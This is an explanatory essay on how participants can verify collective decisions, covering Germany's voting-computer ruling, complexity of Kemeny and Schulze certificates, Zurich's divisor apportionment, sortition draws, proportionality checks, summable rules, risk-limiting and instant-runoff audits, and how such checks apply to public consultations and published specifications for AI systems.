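Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) applied this argument to voting computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines served about two million eligible voters in five states at the 2005 federal election. Voters pressed keys, and the machine stored their votes on a memory module, counted them and displayed the totals. A federal institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the institute's reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

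The court ruled that using these machines was unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A display that confirms a vote does not meet this standard, and neither does a recount by the machine, which only rereads the same stored votes. Publishing the software would not have been enough either, because only specialists could evaluate it. The court was strict because one faulty or manipulated program can affect every machine that runs it, while falsifying paper ballots on that scale carries a high risk of discovery.

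Voting computers remain lawful in Germany if they leave a record that ordinary people can check, such as a paper slip that each voter inspects before officials collect it. The court saw no constitutional need for faster results, since officials usually have a preliminary result from paper ballots within hours. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had made mistakes. Germany made no further moves to adopt machines that meet the court's conditions, according to *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* by the National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that promotes democracy abroad.

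The ruling does not bind companies that ask people how a chatbot should behave. But a company that collects the answers on its own servers and announces a winner is asking people to trust it in the same way Nedap did. Even with Community Notes, which publishes its ratings and code, only people with programming skills can repeat the calculations.

### Publicity in political philosophy

Philosophers call similar demands "publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes Immanuel Kant's view that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls set a stronger requirement, that people must be able to know the principles of justice and know that others know them. For Rawls, the principles must also be definite enough for people to work out what they require, and people must be able to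 verify whether others comply.

Kemeny's rule for 50 alternatives is public and definite, but participants may be unable to verify that an organiser has followed it. Rawls's conditions also count against rules that add up everyone's welfare, because nobody can check how much another person benefits. Rawls used this argument to support distributing goods such as income rather than welfare. Requiring verification could therefore exclude a welfare sum that a computer can calculate in seconds.

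The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that justice sometimes has to rely on good faith. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone expected everyone else to "do his bit", although nobody could say exactly how much that was. One answer is that verification matters more as people's sacrifices grow relative to the benefits, because people who give up a lot need assurance that others are not exploiting them. By this reasoning, participants might trust a company to count votes on a chatbot's default tone, but they should be able to check a vote on what it tells people about medicine.

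### What simple rules cost

Simple rules can also produce bad results. Brandt and colleagues recount a case from AD 105, when the Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a group of prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters and would have won a plurality vote, although a majority preferred banishment to acquittal. A senator who wanted a harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal to execute the prisoners, and banishment won.

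Many cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget, and usually fund the projects with the most votes. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Social Choice* that this rule is provably suboptimal in both fairness and efficiency. Suppose a city can afford ten equally expensive projects. Of 100 residents, 51 support ten projects in the north and 49 support ten in the south. The rule funds all ten northern projects and none in the south.

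The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among residents and spends each resident's share only on projects that resident supports. The northerners can afford five projects and the southerners four, and the city needs another rule for the money left over. The method is harder to explain, but a slight majority can no longer take the whole budget. The small Polish city of Wieliczka tried it first, and other cities followed.

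People also accept many procedures that they cannot fully check. The German court allows postal voting, although the public cannot watch over those ballots as it can at a polling station. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023) reports that the judges upheld, by five votes to three, a seat-allocation law whose details most voters could not understand from its text. The majority reasoned that the law mainly addresses election officials and that voters can learn about its effects elsewhere, for example from model calculations the authorities had published. The three dissenting judges replied that voters must be able to see from the law itself how their votes may affect parliament.

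### Simple, fast and easy to check

People often use "simple" to mean that a rule is easy to state, fast to compute or easy to check, but a rule can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose an organiser asks people about 100 principles for a chatbot, and each participant names three decisions, such as "accept principle 12" or "reject principle 80". The organiser must then accept or reject each principle so that every participant gets at least one of their three decisions. Finding a set of decisions that does this is NP-hard, because the problem is a form of 3-SAT. But once the organiser publishes the decisions, each participant can check the result by looking up the three they named. If the organiser announces that no such set exists, participants have no similarly easy way to check.

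| Procedure | Simple to state | Fast to compute | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny's rule with 50 alternatives | Yes | No | No |
| A package with one of each person's three decisions | Yes | No | Yes, if one exists |
| A random draw on a company's own computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zurich's seat allocation (explained below) | No | Yes | Yes |

### Certificates for winners

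A certificate is a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm a result much faster than they could find it. A Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other head to head, has a very short certificate. With 50 alternatives, the organiser publishes the winner's 49 results from the pairwise matrix, and anyone can see that it won them all. An audit of the ballots can test whether the matrix is right.

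The Schulze method also has short certificates. In the earlier example, A has chains of victories of strength 65 to both B and C. Checking that A beats both doesn't require a search for chains back to A, because at most 60 participants prefer any one rival to A, so every chain that ends at A has a strength of at most 60.

Under Kemeny's rule, refuting a false claim about the best ranking is easier than proving a true one. If an organiser announces B > C > A, which has 130 disagreements, a critic can refute it by presenting A > B > C, which has 120. But to prove that A > B > C is the best ranking, the organiser has to rule out every other ranking.

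This difference corresponds to the one between NP and coNP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NP has short evidence, such as a list of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A problem in coNP is the opposite question, such as whether no such group exists, so its "no" answers have short evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some "yes" answers to problems in coNP have no short proof.

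Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, proved that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. They also explain why a short certificate for every Kemeny ranking is unlikely. If every Kemeny ranking had one, an organiser could prove that every possible ranking has more than, for example, 5,000 disagreements by publishing a Kemeny ranking, its certificate and its number of disagreements. Claims of this kind are as hard to prove as anything in coNP, so every true coNP claim would have a short proof, and NP and coNP would be equal.

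A certificate for the winner alone would have the same consequence. As an earlier section explained, deciding whether an alternative is a Kemeny winner is complete for a class called parallel access to NP. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with one batch of questions to a device that answers NP questions instantly. The class contains all of coNP, because a program can reverse the device's answers, for example to determine that no group of 300 mutual friends exists. Completeness also means that a program can turn any question in the class into an election.

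A program could therefore construct an election that A wins exactly when no group of 300 mutual friends exists. A certificate for A's victory would be a short proof that no such group exists. In technical terms, the Kemeny winner problem is not in NP if NP and coNP differ (*Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, 2018). *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for Dodgson's rule, whose winner problem is equally hard.

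These results concern the worst case as the number of alternatives grows. For 20 alternatives, a critic with the pairwise matrix can compute the Kemeny ranking on a laptop in less than half a second, so the critic needs no certificate. But the critic must still trust the program, and people who cannot write one must take the critic's word for the result.

### Evidence for a particular election

An organiser can sometimes prove a Kemeny result even though no method is likely to work for every election. To prove that A won in the example, the organiser only has to show that every ranking with B or C on top has more than 120 disagreements. The sums given earlier for the subset method show that there are at least 130 with B on top and at least 150 with C on top, and anyone can check these bounds by addition.

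With more alternatives, such bounds may be too weak to prove which one won. If the best ranking found has 5,000 disagreements and the organiser can prove only that every ranking has at least 4,950, that ranking is within about 1% of the minimum, but a better ranking might put a different alternative first. Some search programs can prove that no better ranking exists by recording why each group of rankings they skip cannot contain one. A separate, much simpler program can check this record, but in the worst case the record becomes too long to store.

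Organisers can also prove that the counting software is correct. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) presents a program for the single transferable vote, the version of instant-runoff voting that fills several seats. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof guarantees that the program fills the right number of seats, and that every candidate it elects by quota appears on some ballot and met the quota at a recorded stage of the count. With 100 ballots and two seats, the quota is 34 votes.

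These three guarantees alone would not catch a program that eliminated the wrong candidate. But the program also returns the intermediate states of the count, so observers can recalculate each transfer and elimination.

A correct count can still give the wrong result if somebody has changed the ballots. *vVote* (2014) describes an electronic voting system for the Australian state of Victoria that provides evidence for three separate checks. Voters can check that the system recorded the vote they intended and that this vote reached the count unaltered, and anyone can check that the encrypted votes produce the announced result. The system handled only some of the votes and ran alongside a paper system without such proofs, so it could not verify the overall result. Few voters can follow the cryptography, so most would depend on experts.

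### Zurich's published divisors

Since 2006, Zurich has allocated council seats with a method that is hard to carry out by hand but easy to check. Each district must get its fixed number of seats, and each party must get its fair share across all districts. Rounding the seats in each district separately can leave a party with more or less than its fair share.

Suppose three districts have five seats each, and two parties, X and Y, have 78,500 and 71,500 votes in total. At 10,000 votes a seat, X deserves 7.85 seats and Y 7.15, which round to 8 and 7. But if each district rounded its own result, X would win three seats in each, or nine in total. A computer therefore searches for a divisor for each party and each district. In this example the district divisors are equal, so one number per party is enough (10,300 for X and 9,700 for Y).

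| District | X's votes | Divided by 10,300 | X's seats | Y's votes | Divided by 9,700 | Y's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | 2.52 | 3 | 24,000 | 2.47 | 2 |
| 2 | 27,000 | 2.62 | 3 | 23,000 | 2.37 | 2 |
| 3 | 25,500 | 2.48 | 2 | 24,500 | 2.53 | 3 |

Finding the divisors takes an algorithm, but anyone with a pocket calculator can check the result by dividing, rounding and adding up the seats. Mathematicians have proved that, apart from ties, all divisors that meet the conditions give the same allocation, so officials cannot choose among them to favour a party. Citizens have to trust that theorem or ask someone who understands it.

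People can easily check an outcome and still object to it. In district 3, X has more votes than Y but gets fewer seats, because the method corrects the overall balance there. X's supporters can confirm from the arithmetic that officials followed the rule, but they may still think the rule is wrong.

### Drawing a citizens' assembly in public

Citizens' assemblies are groups of randomly selected people who discuss a public issue. Organisers want each assembly to match the population in features such as age and region, so they cannot simply draw names from the volunteers. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), the simple selection methods in use at the time did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of being chosen. Fairer algorithms followed, and *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) reports that organisers used one to select Germany's assembly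 on nutrition.

If the draw took place inside a computer, volunteers would be in much the same position as Nedap's voters. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, cite a remedy that Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proposed in 2021. The algorithm prepares a list of, say, 1,000 panels that all have the required mix of people, and some panels may appear more than once. The organiser publishes the list with code numbers instead of names, then picks a panel by drawing three digits from a lottery machine in front of an audience. A volunteer who is on 60 of the panels can see that they have a 6% chance of being selected.

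The audience can see that the draw is random, and volunteers can compare their chances, but neither group can easily tell whether another list would have been fairer. Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) makes the choice of panel as random as the required mix allows, and examines how transparent its algorithms are and how well they resist manipulation.

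### Whether an outcome represents everyone

Participants may also want to check a property of the outcome, such as whether it represents groups in proportion to their size. Suppose 100 participants approve or reject 100 principles, and the organiser adopts ten. Under a weak requirement called justified representation, any ten participants who all approve the same principle must include someone who approves at least one adopted principle. This is easy to check by counting, for each rejected principle, the supporters who approve none of the adopted ones. The outcome violates the requirement if any of these counts is ten or more.

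Extended justified representation is stricter. For example, any 30 participants who all approve the same three principles must include someone who approves at least three adopted ones, and any 50 who all approve the same five must include someone who approves at least five adopted ones. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that a program can quickly find an outcome that meets this requirement, but checking whether a given outcome meets it is coNP-hard. There are about 75 million ways to choose five principles from one hundred, and a checker may have to consider many of them.

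A group that the outcome neglects can prove this by listing its members and what they approve. The organiser, however, has no short general way to prove that no such group exists. If a fast method produced the outcome, participants can check it by running the method again, but they can't do this when, for instance, a company writes a list of principles itself and then claims that the list represents its users. Elkind and colleagues also prove that even the weak requirement is coNP-hard to check when decisions are made over several rounds, such as choosing one charity each year.

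Changing the requirement can make it both stricter and easier to check. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) proposes a version called EJR+. Any 30 participants who all approve the same rejected principle must include someone who approves at least three adopted ones, and similar requirements apply to other group sizes. For each rejected principle, a checker counts the supporters who approve fewer than one, two, three and so on of the adopted principles. With 90 rejected principles and ten thresholds, this takes at most 900 counts. Several fast voting rules always satisfy EJR+, so an organiser loses little by choosing the version that people can check.

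### From an agreed text to a trained model

Even if participants have checked every step and agree on a text describing how an AI system should behave, a developer still has to train a model to follow it. A vote count can't verify that training.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public text of this kind, though OpenAI decides what it contains rather than putting it to a vote. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models do not fully follow it. Training may lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and training can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

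Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec as of March 2026. They used 596 short test conversations on 225 points in the Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, passed the most, at 89%.

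The 15-point gap is good evidence that the newer model follows the Spec better on simple, everyday requests, though part of the gap may come from changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The two-point gap between GPT-5.4 Thinking and the older GPT-5 Thinking is too small to mean much. A grader may also favour responses like its own, but Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by comparing the grading instructions with human judgments of sample responses.

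The tests are not a random sample of what users ask, so the 87% does not mean that the model breaks the Spec in 13% of real conversations. Serious and minor violations count equally, and the tests leave out images, agents that act on a user's behalf, and deliberate attempts to trick the model. There are also fewer than three tests per point on average. Even with three tests, a model that breaks a rule a quarter of the time would have a 42% chance of passing all three.

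Outsiders can check a model's response against the published rules, and a single conversation can be enough to show that the model broke one. To show that it follows the rules in general, they would need many more tests, chosen by people the developer does not control. They cannot verify this with a recount, as German voters can with paper ballots, because even a complete record of the model's training would not show how it will respond to a new request.

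## Counting in parts and auditing by sample

Unlike a model's behaviour, votes can be recounted. People can check a count most easily at their own polling station, where they can watch officials handle every ballot. These local checks protect the overall result only if anyone can work it out from the local results. Under plurality voting this is simple, because each station publishes a total for every candidate and anyone can add them up.

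A rule is summable if any batch of ballots can be summarized as a list of numbers that meets three conditions. Adding the lists for two batches, entry by entry, gives the list for the combined batch. The combined list is enough to find the winner. The length of the list does not depend on the number of ballots and grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of alternatives, m.

| Rule | Numbers per station | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 20 alternatives |
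|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | m | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Schulze, ranked pairs, Kemeny | m(m − 1) | 20 | 90 | 380 |
| Instant-runoff | up to m × 2^(m−1) | 80 | 5,120 | 10.5 million |

Instant-runoff voting needs so many numbers because the eliminations depend partly on votes cast at other stations. Each station therefore has to report, for every possible set of remaining alternatives, how its ballots would divide among them. With m alternatives there are 2^m such sets, with an average of m/2 alternatives per set, so a station reports m × 2^(m−1) numbers.

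Summability has little to do with computing time. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute, but it is summable because it needs only the pairwise matrix. Instant-runoff takes a fraction of a second to compute but is not summable.

### Two precincts that agree on the wrong winner

One might hope to save space by having each station report only its own instant-runoff winner. Suppose two precincts have 100 voters each.

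| Ranking | Precinct 1 | Precinct 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 25 | 45 | 70 |

In precinct 1, C has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and A beats B by 55 to 45. In precinct 2, B is eliminated, and A beats C by 55 to 45. A wins both precincts, but when officials combine the ballots, A has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated. B then beats C by 130 to 70.

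The longer list avoids this mistake. Precinct 1 also reports that B would lead C by 75 to 25 if A were eliminated, and precinct 2 reports 55 to 45 for the same case. Adding these counts gives the correct result for the final round.

Stations could instead report one round at a time. With ten candidates, each station would send ten totals, wait to hear who was eliminated, send nine new totals, and so on, for at most 54 numbers in all. But every station would have to keep its ballots at hand, and one late station would delay every round.

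### The shortest possible report

Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues asked in *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate* how short a local report could be under each rule. They call two batches of ballots equivalent if the rule would choose the same winner with either one, whatever other ballots were added. An official only has to report which class of equivalent batches the station's ballots belong to, so the minimum number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up. They call this minimum the rule's compilation complexity.

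For a station with 1,000 ballots and ten candidates, plurality needs 72 bits and Borda needs at most about 120. Sending every full ranking takes about 22,000 bits, which is less than three kilobytes. A phone could send that instantly, so the size of the report is rarely a technical problem. Chevaleyre and colleagues care more that voters can check the result. Party delegates can check a few totals against the ballots, and newspapers can print them, but neither is practical for a list of thousands of numbers.

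In *Voting Compilation Revisited*, Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026) start instead from the report and ask which kinds of report could be the shortest possible for some rule. They prove that any such report must be decomposable, meaning that if two batches of ballots have the same report, they must still have the same report after the same ballots are added to both.

A list of who beats whom fails this test. Suppose a station has three voters and reports only that A beats B, while two voters elsewhere prefer B. A wins 3 to 2 if the station's vote was unanimous but loses 2 to 3 if it was split 2 to 1. Copeland's rule uses only the direction of each overall majority, but stations must still report the size of each local majority. If everyone ranks all the alternatives, half of the pairwise matrix is enough, because the other half follows from the number of voters.

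Rules that fill several seats can need information that approval totals leave out. If 50 of 100 people approve one principle and 50 approve another, a rule that aims to represent everyone needs to know whether these are the same 50 people, which the two totals do not show. Karia and Lang's *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules* extends the analysis to several rules of this kind.

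### Moving the ballots to one place

Most organisers of instant-runoff elections avoid the problem by collecting the ballots, or electronic records of them, and counting them centrally. The computing is then easy, but the collection can go wrong.

The Maine Monitor's *Inside the 17-hour final day of Maine’s ranked-choice voting count* describes the state's June 2026 primaries. Police brought memory sticks and hand-counted ballots from 487 municipalities to the state capital. Some towns had sent the wrong stick or none at all, so officers had to drive back for other materials. One candidate's name had a full stop after the middle initial in most but not all columns of a spreadsheet, and the software treated the two versions as different people. Staff corrected this before they ran the count, but if they had missed it, the split could have eliminated the candidate too early. They announced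 the winners ten days after the election.

Washington DC held its first ranked-choice primary a week after Maine's. It planned to report only first choices on election night, according to PBS. In the nine-candidate Democratic primary for an at-large council seat, the leader had 34% of first choices and reached 51% after eight rounds. *DC's First Ranked Choice Election* (Griffiths, 2026) takes these preliminary figures from FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. To let anyone calculate that result from local figures, each precinct would have had to publish up to 2,304 numbers, compared with 72 for a pairwise rule.

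The Fulcrum's *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model* says the count took about ten days. Instant-runoff was only one reason. The city's Board of Elections accepts mail ballots with the right postmark for up to ten days after the election, according to its voter guide (DCBOE, 2026), so a complete plurality count would have had to wait for them too.

New York City's elections board made a more serious mistake in the 2021 mayoral primary, when it published a first ranked-choice count that included about 135,000 test ballots staff had left in the system. The total was far higher than the number reported on election night, and Eric Adams's campaign publicly questioned the difference. The board withdrew the figures the same day. The test ballots belonged to no polling station, so they could not have been included in a result that anyone could rebuild from local totals.

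Summable rules make some of these mistakes easier to find, but they do not prevent them. In November 2026, election staff in Lucas County, Ohio, had to rebuild their database and forgot to import the results from 2,567 early ballots. ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026) reports that the Republican candidate for a state House seat had appeared to win by 40 votes, and that adding the missing ballots put the Democrat ahead. Workers found the gap while checking their absentee reports and confirmed it as they prepared for a recount. The county had already certified the wrong winner, even though the computer only had to add up votes.

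### Publishing every ballot

If an organiser publishes an anonymous record of every ballot, outsiders can repeat a central count. FairVote's *Analyzing Washington, DC's primary results* says that Washington did this and that most US places with ranked-choice voting do the same.

Supporters of ranked-choice voting analysed these records and found an error in Alameda County, California. In November 2022, some voters in an Oakland school-board race left the first-choice column blank and marked a second choice. The software should have moved that choice up at once, but officials had chosen a setting that left such ballots out of the first round. Leaving out those few ballots caused the software to eliminate Mike Hutchinson, who should have won, and the county certified Nick Resnick. The county admitted the error in late December.

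Publishing ballots can also expose voters, because a full ranking of ten candidates can be distinctive enough to identify who cast it. A vote buyer could tell each seller to rank a particular candidate first and the other nine in an assigned order, then look for that order in the published records. The other nine can be ordered in 362,880 ways, far more than there are voters in a precinct, so a match would be good evidence that the seller obeyed.

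The full instant-runoff table has a similar weakness. Anyone can use it to work out how many ballots rank exactly a given set of candidates above another candidate, and an unusual order can stand out in a small precinct. A pairwise matrix reveals much less, although even a plurality total reveals everyone's vote if a precinct is unanimous. Organisers can reduce the risk by merging small precincts or publishing fewer rankings per ballot, but outsiders can then check less.

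Published records also prove nothing about whether the scanner read the paper correctly. For that, somebody has to look at the paper.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots and either finds strong evidence for the reported winner or leads to a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Colorado held the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017, and The Fulcrum reports that all counties there now conduct one before certifying results.

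Officials first check that the paper ballots are trustworthy, for example that nobody could have added or removed any in storage. They then commit to the reported results and a list of where every ballot is. After that, they roll dice in public to choose a starting number for a program that picks the ballots to audit. Anyone who knew the selection earlier could tamper with ballots outside it. The method Washington, D.C., used for a special election held on the same day as its primary was weaker in this respect. DCBOE scheduled the random choice of precincts for 22 May, more than three weeks before the vote, and promised to post the selection online (DCBOE 2026).

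The auditors then examine ballots one at a time and update a statistic, T. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) describes a standard test called BRAVO. Suppose officials report that A beat B by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. T starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies it by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, and each ballot for B multiplies it by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. The auditors confirm A's victory once T reaches 1/0.05 = 20. They can switch to a full hand count at any point if this takes too long.

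The test works because T does not tend to grow if A did not win. If the vote was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.1 or 0.9, so on average T stays the same. T then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If B won, the chance is even smaller.

Blom and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of ballots when the reported result is correct:

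[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [p_w ln(2s) + p_l ln(2 − 2s)].

Here α is the risk limit, p_w and p_l are the winner's and loser's shares of all ballots, and s is p_w / (p_w + p_l). For a 10-point margin and a 5% risk limit, the formula gives 3.043 / 0.00501, or about 608 ballots. If 335 of them are for A and 273 for B, T is about 23.7 and the audit can stop. As with other random samples, the number of ballots needed hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

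Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if they can compare each one with its own electronic record. Suppose the records show A ahead of B by 10 points, but A did not win. Correcting one record changes A's lead by at most two votes, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that 59 randomly chosen records all match their ballots is then at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

| Reported result | Expected ballots with BRAVO | Ballots compared with records, if all match |
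|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 608 | 59 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | about 60,000 | 598 |

Any mismatch increases the number of ballots officials need to check. When the lead is as small as 40 votes, as it first was in Ohio, sampling saves little work and officials may as well count every ballot.

### Auditing an instant-runoff winner

An instant-runoff count has many steps, and an error in one can change all the later ones. Auditors could check every elimination, but some don't affect who wins. Blom, Stuckey and Teague's program, RAIRE, looks for a few simple assertions that together rule out a win by any other candidate. Each assertion compares two vote totals, so auditors can test it like a contest between two candidates and use the same sample for all of them.

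Suppose a large electorate votes in the same proportions as the earlier 100 participants: 40% rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, A, B. Three assertions are enough to prove that A is the instant-runoff winner:

- A has more first places than C (40% to 25%), so A is not eliminated first.
- B has more first places than C (35% to 25%), so B is not eliminated first.
- Without C, A beats B (65% to 35%).

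The second assertion matters because if B had gone out first, A would have lost the final round to C by 40% to 60%.

RAIRE can also use a stronger kind of assertion, which compares one candidate's lowest possible total with another's highest. A's total is always at least 40%, because 40% of ballots rank A first. While A remains in the count, B's total can't exceed 35%, because the other 65% of ballots rank A above B. A therefore can't be eliminated before B, whatever happens to C. The only other assertion needed is that B has more first places than C.

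But the two assertions take more ballots to audit than the original three. By the formula above, confirming the difference between 40% and 35% requires about 1,800 ballots at a 5% risk limit, while the hardest of the original three assertions requires about 370. RAIRE chooses the set estimated to require the fewest ballots. Observers don't have to trust this choice, because they can check for themselves that the assertions exclude every elimination order with a different winner.

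### The San Francisco pilot

San Francisco tried the method after its November 2019 election for district attorney (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020, *You can do RLAs for IRV*). The four candidates could be eliminated in 24 orders, 18 of which would have elected someone other than the reported winner of the audited ballots. RAIRE produced 11 assertions that ruled out all 18.

The auditors compared 200 paper ballots with their electronic records and confirmed every assertion. The estimated risk was 0.003, below the limit of 0.05. The work took less than six person-hours, not counting the time to fetch the ballots. Blom and colleagues conclude that auditing instant-runoff need not take more work than auditing simpler rules, although it is harder to understand. An instant-runoff audit is somewhat more likely to end in an unnecessary full count, because any one of several tests can fail by chance.

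The pilot covered only postal ballots, because the city's system could not match ballots from polling stations with their records, so it did not confirm who won the election. Suzy Loftus won among the postal ballots, but Chesa Boudin won overall, by 86,696 to 83,865 in the last round of the full count. If that was the closest comparison, an audit of the whole election would have needed roughly 400 ballots, provided that all of them matched.

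### Elections with several seats

The single transferable vote is harder to audit when it fills more than one seat, because candidates with more votes than they need pass on the surplus. In the earlier example with 100 ballots, two seats and a quota of 34, a candidate with 40 first places has a surplus of six, so under a common version of the rule each of the 40 ballots moves to its next choice with a value of 6/40, or 0.15. If the true total were 38, the value would be about 0.11. A small error in the first round therefore changes every later total that includes those ballots, and an assertion about a later round has to hold for a range of possible values.

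Blom and colleagues developed audits for two-seat elections, then extended them in 2025 to elections with three or more seats. Their method requires that somebody win a seat in the first round. As the number of seats rises, the method becomes less likely to confirm every winner, but it can often still confirm some of them. An organiser who used this rule to choose ten principles for a chatbot might therefore be able to prove that six belong on the list, but not the other four.

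### Auditing a consultation about an AI system

Organisers of a global vote on an AI system's principles could use regional tallies in the same way. With a Borda count or a pairwise rule, local groups could check their own region's figures, and anyone could add up the regions. The Moral Machine system's average of voters' weights can also be calculated from regional tallies, since each region only has to publish 23 sums and its number of voters. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median to resist exaggeration, but regional medians cannot be combined this way because the medians of two regions do not determine the median of both together. Regions could instead round the weights to 100 levels and publish how many people are at each level.

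RLHF normally trains a neural network on all the comparisons together, and a developer cannot simply add two networks trained on separate regions. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in steps. Each region could calculate its share of an adjustment, and the developer could add the shares, but every region would have to send a new report at every step. Each report would contain as many numbers as the network, often billions, so people could not check them by hand.

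Organisers can also commit to their records before an audit, for example by publishing a hash of each record, which is a short code computed from it. Nobody can feasibly produce a different record with the same hash, so the organiser cannot alter an answer afterwards without detection. Each record should include a secret random number, because outsiders could otherwise hash every possible ranking and see which one matches. Participants could use a copy of their record to check that their answer is included, but the copy could also help them prove to a vote buyer how they voted.

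Auditors could then re-interview randomly chosen participants instead of inspecting paper. Suppose A leads B by 10 points among the records, but only because somebody invented participants who support A. At least 10% of the records must be fake. If auditors try to visit 29 participants chosen at random from the records, they have less than a 5% chance of missing the fraud. Those visits would cost little compared with a survey of millions.

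Checking what participants said is harder. The 59 comparisons in the earlier calculation work because a paper ballot does not change after the vote, but people forget their answers and change their minds. If 10% would answer differently a month later, an auditor who asks the same question again will find many mismatches even though every record is accurate. Auditors should instead show people the record and ask whether they submitted it. They also have to treat anyone they cannot reach as a possible error, and a few missing people in a sample of 59 are enough to prevent confirmation.

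Some inputs to AI systems have no independent record. A thumbs-up exists only in the company's logs, and few users could confirm months later which answers they had liked. When a system simulates an electorate each time a user types a prompt, nobody has voted, so an auditor can confirm only that the program counted the predicted votes correctly. To test the predictions, the auditor would have to show the same responses to randomly chosen people and ask them to vote. The auditor could then estimate how often the simulation picks the wrong winner, but could not confirm the winner for a particular prompt unless people had voted on it.

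## Explaining an outcome to the people who took part

An audit can convince participants that an organiser counted their ballots correctly, but the losing side may still ask why the result is right. In the earlier example with 100 participants, the Borda count elects B with 110 points to A's 105. Someone who prefers A can check the addition and still not see why these points should decide the outcome, especially since 65 of the 100 prefer A to B.

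In *Explainable Voting* (2020), Peters, Procaccia and colleagues point out that a record of a program's steps lets voters confirm that the program followed the rule but gives them little reason to think the decision is good. For that, they need a justification, a step-by-step argument that derives the outcome from principles they accept and the ballots cast.

### Five tasters and three wines

Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions* (2022), give a small example. Five tasters rank three wines, Amarone (A), Brunello (B) and Chianti (C). Two rank them C, B, A. The other three rank them B, C, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The Borda count gives B and C six points each and A three, so B and C tie. The tie also follows from four principles that do not mention points:

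- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- Neutrality: if the alternatives swap names on every ballot, the winners swap names in the same way.
- Pareto: an alternative cannot win if everybody ranks some other alternative above it.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups would choose some of the same winners, exactly those shared winners win when the groups vote together.

The argument divides the tasters into a group of two and a group of three.

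| Step | Ballots | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, A and B, C, A | Both tasters rank B above A (Pareto) | A cannot win |
| 2 | The same two | Swapping the names B and C gives the same two ballots (neutrality, anonymity) | B and C tie |
| 3 | C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B | Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots (neutrality, anonymity) | All three wines tie |
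| 4 | All five | B and C are the winners that both groups share (reinforcement) | B and C tie |

Anyone who accepts the four principles has to accept the tie, whichever rule the organiser used to find it.

### How a program finds the argument

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, showed how to automate the search for a justification. The audience first chooses principles it accepts. The program then lists every possible election among the same voters, including those in which some don't vote, and treats each election's set of winners as an unknown. Each application of a principle becomes a constraint on these unknowns, such as "if these two groups share a winner, the combined group elects exactly the shared winners".

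The program then adds the constraint that the real election does not have the outcome that needs justifying. If no choice of winners can satisfy all the constraints, the principles force that outcome. In that case, a standard solver looks for a small set of constraints that contradict each other but become consistent if any one is removed. This set contains everything the argument needs, but it does not show the order of the reasoning. *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (2022) adds a method for turning the set into a step-by-step argument.

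The list of hypothetical elections grows very fast. With m alternatives, each voter can cast any of m! rankings or stay at home, so there are (m! + 1)^n − 1 possible elections with n voters, excluding the one in which nobody votes. The list is much shorter if the program ignores who cast which ballot.

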